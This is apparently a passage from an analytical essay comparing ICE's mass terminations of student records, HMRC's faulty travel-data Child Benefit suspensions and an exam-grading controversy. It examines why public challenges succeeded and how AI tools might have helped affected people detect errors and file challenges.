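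In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Bushireddy v. Lyons* that ICE's termination of a student's record was arbitrary, and barred ICE from ending her record again for any reason not found in law. ICE had ended about 5,500 records on its own initiative from January to early May 2025, compared with about six in 2024. Other students were still waiting for judgments after the ruling. A court in South Dakota ruled for a postdoctoral researcher in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

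### Child Benefit

HMRC did not expect trouble from its travel-data checks because it had tested them on a small scale. In the pilot, from March to December 2024, it gave the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and received 4,262 matches, according to the NAO. A check of payroll records cleared 527 of them. HMRC stopped payments to 3,656 others and eventually found that 2,245 were not entitled to the benefit.

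HMRC's process changed in three ways before the full rollout. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced staff who were meant to do it were unavailable and temporary staff would find it too difficult. They also chose a longer form for travel to most European countries. Finally, the Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel instead of one, so HMRC could question a parent's absence from before the child was born. HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had started.

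Staff opened each enquiry by hand, so HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making. But the computer match largely determined which families lost their money.

HMRC received 141 calls about the checks in the week of 8 September and 2,156 in the week of 13 October. Around then it realised it needed to act, but in that week and the next it opened 9,839 more enquiries, about two fifths of the total. Formal complaints about Child Benefit did not rise. HMRC also heard from MPs and the press. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* credited its own reporters and the Guardian with revealing the suspensions. One family had not flown because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

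Northern Irish families drew attention to the fault, although they made up about 800 of the 23,794 families. That is 3.4%, only slightly more than Northern Ireland's share of the UK population, so a comparison of group sizes would barely have picked them out. But some had come home through Dublin, which gave reporters a simple explanation of what could go wrong.

HMRC's internal audit in December 2025 found that no senior official had been responsible for the scheme. Staff had made the main decisions without enough scrutiny, and nobody had formally assessed the risks to claimants.

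The published counts of wrongly suspended families range from "over 8000", in the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, to more than 17,000, in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The lower figure apparently leaves out 5,327 families whom the payroll check cleared after HMRC had stopped their payments. With them, the auditors' total is 14,156, or 59%. The higher figure probably includes families whose payments HMRC restarted before it finished checking. Even 14,156 may be slightly too high, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents.

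This was the only one of the three systems that the government repaired and put back into use. Since March 2026, HMRC has checked payroll records first and given families at least a month to reply before it stops any money. It restarted with 50 new enquiries a week. By April, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

### What the cases had in common

The table compares the three cases on five points and sets a slower or failed challenge beside each.

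| | Exam grades | Student records | Child Benefit | A slower or failed challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were many people hit at once? | Yes, on one morning | Yes, over several weeks | Yes, 90% of enquiries within six weeks | HMRC's pilot, spread over nine months |
| Could they show the decision was wrong? | Partly, with mock results and teachers' grades | Yes, with a dismissed charge | Yes, with payslips or a child at a UK school | Robodebt, which could require payslips from long-ended jobs |
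| Could they find one another? | Yes, at school | Yes, through universities and lawyers | Yes, through the press | Robodebt, whose early tribunal rulings were private |
| Was the remedy urgent? | Yes, for university places | Yes, to avoid deportation | Yes, for household income | Michigan's fraud findings, often collected much later |
| Could somebody halt the whole system? | Yes, ministers | Yes, ICE, under pressure from judges | Yes, HMRC | The students' visas |

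HMRC's pilot shows how much the pace of mistakes matters. It stopped payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them, about 35 a week, and there is no sign of a public outcry. HMRC presented the pilot as a success to the board that oversaw its use of the data, and the board recommended a wider rollout. In the busiest week of the rollout, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries. At the average error rate, about 3,100 of them would have been mistaken.

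Inconclusive evidence was enough for the people affected to make their case. A teacher's estimate is weak evidence of what a student would have scored, but a student predicted three As and given three Cs could show a journalist both sets of grades. In the Dutch scandal, parents whom the risk model had selected partly for their nationality had no comparable evidence to show.

Schools and universities helped people find one another because they could see many cases at once. A teacher could compare a whole class's results with the grades the school had submitted, and a university could look up all its students in SEVIS. By the day of the reversal, the Associated Press had counted more than 1,200 students who had lost their status or visas, according to KQED's *ICE Is Reversing Termination of Legal Status for International Students Around US*. That was about a quarter of the records ICE then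 restored, but enough to show that the terminations were not isolated errors.

The students could use a faster procedure because their cases were urgent. A judge can issue a temporary order within days if waiting would cause serious harm, as the judge in Bushireddy's case did. Michigan's plaintiffs were suing over money the state had already taken, and their cases took years.

The clearest comparison is with the students' visas, which the State Department did not restore. It had revoked about 3,000 of them using the same spreadsheets, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide by the American Institute of Physics. The same students were challenging the same faulty match, but courts generally treat a decision to revoke a visa as beyond their review. Students with restored records can finish their degrees, but if they go home they need a new visa to return. A court did not allow a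 lawsuit against the visa policy as a whole to proceed until March 2026, almost a year later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026).

Formal challenges were decisive only in the student case, where each order could have covered just the people who had sued. Judge Ana Reyes told the lawyers in Patel's case, "I'm trying very hard to get just one person relief." But the government reversed the terminations for everyone because it was losing publicly in many courts at once. Protests, phone calls, MPs and newspapers stopped the exam grades and the Child Benefit checks before many appeals had finished.

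### How far these cases can be trusted

These cases are well known because the protests worked. If other systems wronged as many people and nobody stopped them, most would never have appeared in a newspaper. The pilot's 1,411 mistaken suspensions are public only because the larger rollout failed and the NAO investigated it.

HMRC's other checks suggest that a high error rate alone does not cause a scandal. Its usual Child Benefit enquiries find fraud or error about half the time. About 60% of its enquiries into tax credits, a payment that ended in 2025, found neither, roughly the same as the 59% in the travel-data rollout. The comparison is loose, because the tax credit enquiries may not have stopped people's money first, and HMRC may have spread them over a longer period. But someone who judged systems by the protests they caused would have overlooked the tax credit enquiries.

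Robodebt is a better test of the five conditions because it met several of them and survived. It sent many letters, the debts were urgent, and the minister had the power to end the scheme, but the public outcry of 2016–17 led only to temporary changes.

One possible reason similar protests had such different results is that giving way cost more in some cases than in others. Robodebt's budget depended on billions of dollars in savings, and ending it would have meant refunds. Restoring a student record takes little work, and the higher exam grades cost the Treasury little directly. HMRC had projected savings of £366 million over five years from its travel data, which may be why it repaired the scheme and restarted it. Three cases are too few to test this idea.

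Even a successful protest can leave out some of the people affected. In *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan noted that only students with the means to sue had been able to. When ICE restored students' records, the general reversal also helped those who had stayed without a lawyer, but it came too late for those who had already abandoned their degrees and left the country.

### What AI could have added

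An AI tool for answering HMRC's letters could have found the fault before most families received one. HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries by the middle of September 2025. If 59% were mistaken, about 1,200 eligible families had lost their payments. If one in 20 of those families had used the tool, about 60 users could have shown that they lived in the UK. The payroll check later cleared 22% of all the families, which is more than a third of the 59%, so about 20 of the 60 would have had current payslips from a British employer. HMRC already held the same pay information, so 20 such cases would have strongly suggested that nobody was checking it, while HMRC still had more than 21,000 enquiries to open.

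This would work only if the tool's provider compared its users' cases, with their permission, and told someone who could act. A chatbot that treats every conversation separately would have written 60 good letters without detecting any pattern across them.

Quick filing would have mattered most to the American students who could not afford a lawyer. Their cases were nearly identical, so a tool could have adapted one request for a temporary order to each student's dates and police record. But filing many separate lawsuits is an inefficient use of a court. In Atlanta, a single order restored the records of 133 students. A tool that connected students with a lawyer already preparing a group case would have helped them more than one that wrote 133 complaints.

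AI could not have supplied the evidence. The students won because their charges had been dismissed and the regulations required a conviction, and no letter could have changed either fact for someone with a less clear case. AI also could not have discovered how the State Department and ICE had divided the work. That came out because a judge could order officials to hand over their emails and then question Watson about them in court.

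HMRC noticed the problem because the number of calls jumped, and more AI-assisted contact could also have made such a jump harder to interpret. If software had contacted HMRC for every family that received a letter, including the 38% who were not entitled to the money, the number of calls would have risen with the number of letters, whether or not the checks were accurate. HMRC would then have had to look at what callers were saying, such as how many said they still had a job in Britain.

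A pooled challenge can sometimes get into court when an individual one cannot. In the visa lawsuit, the government argued that courts could not review its decisions to revoke visas. Judge Patti Saris let the case proceed because the plaintiffs, an association of university leaders, were challenging a policy of revoking visas based on a database hit, rather than any single revocation. Plaintiffs who make this argument have to show that many decisions followed the same pattern, and software could help by comparing hundreds of students' notices.
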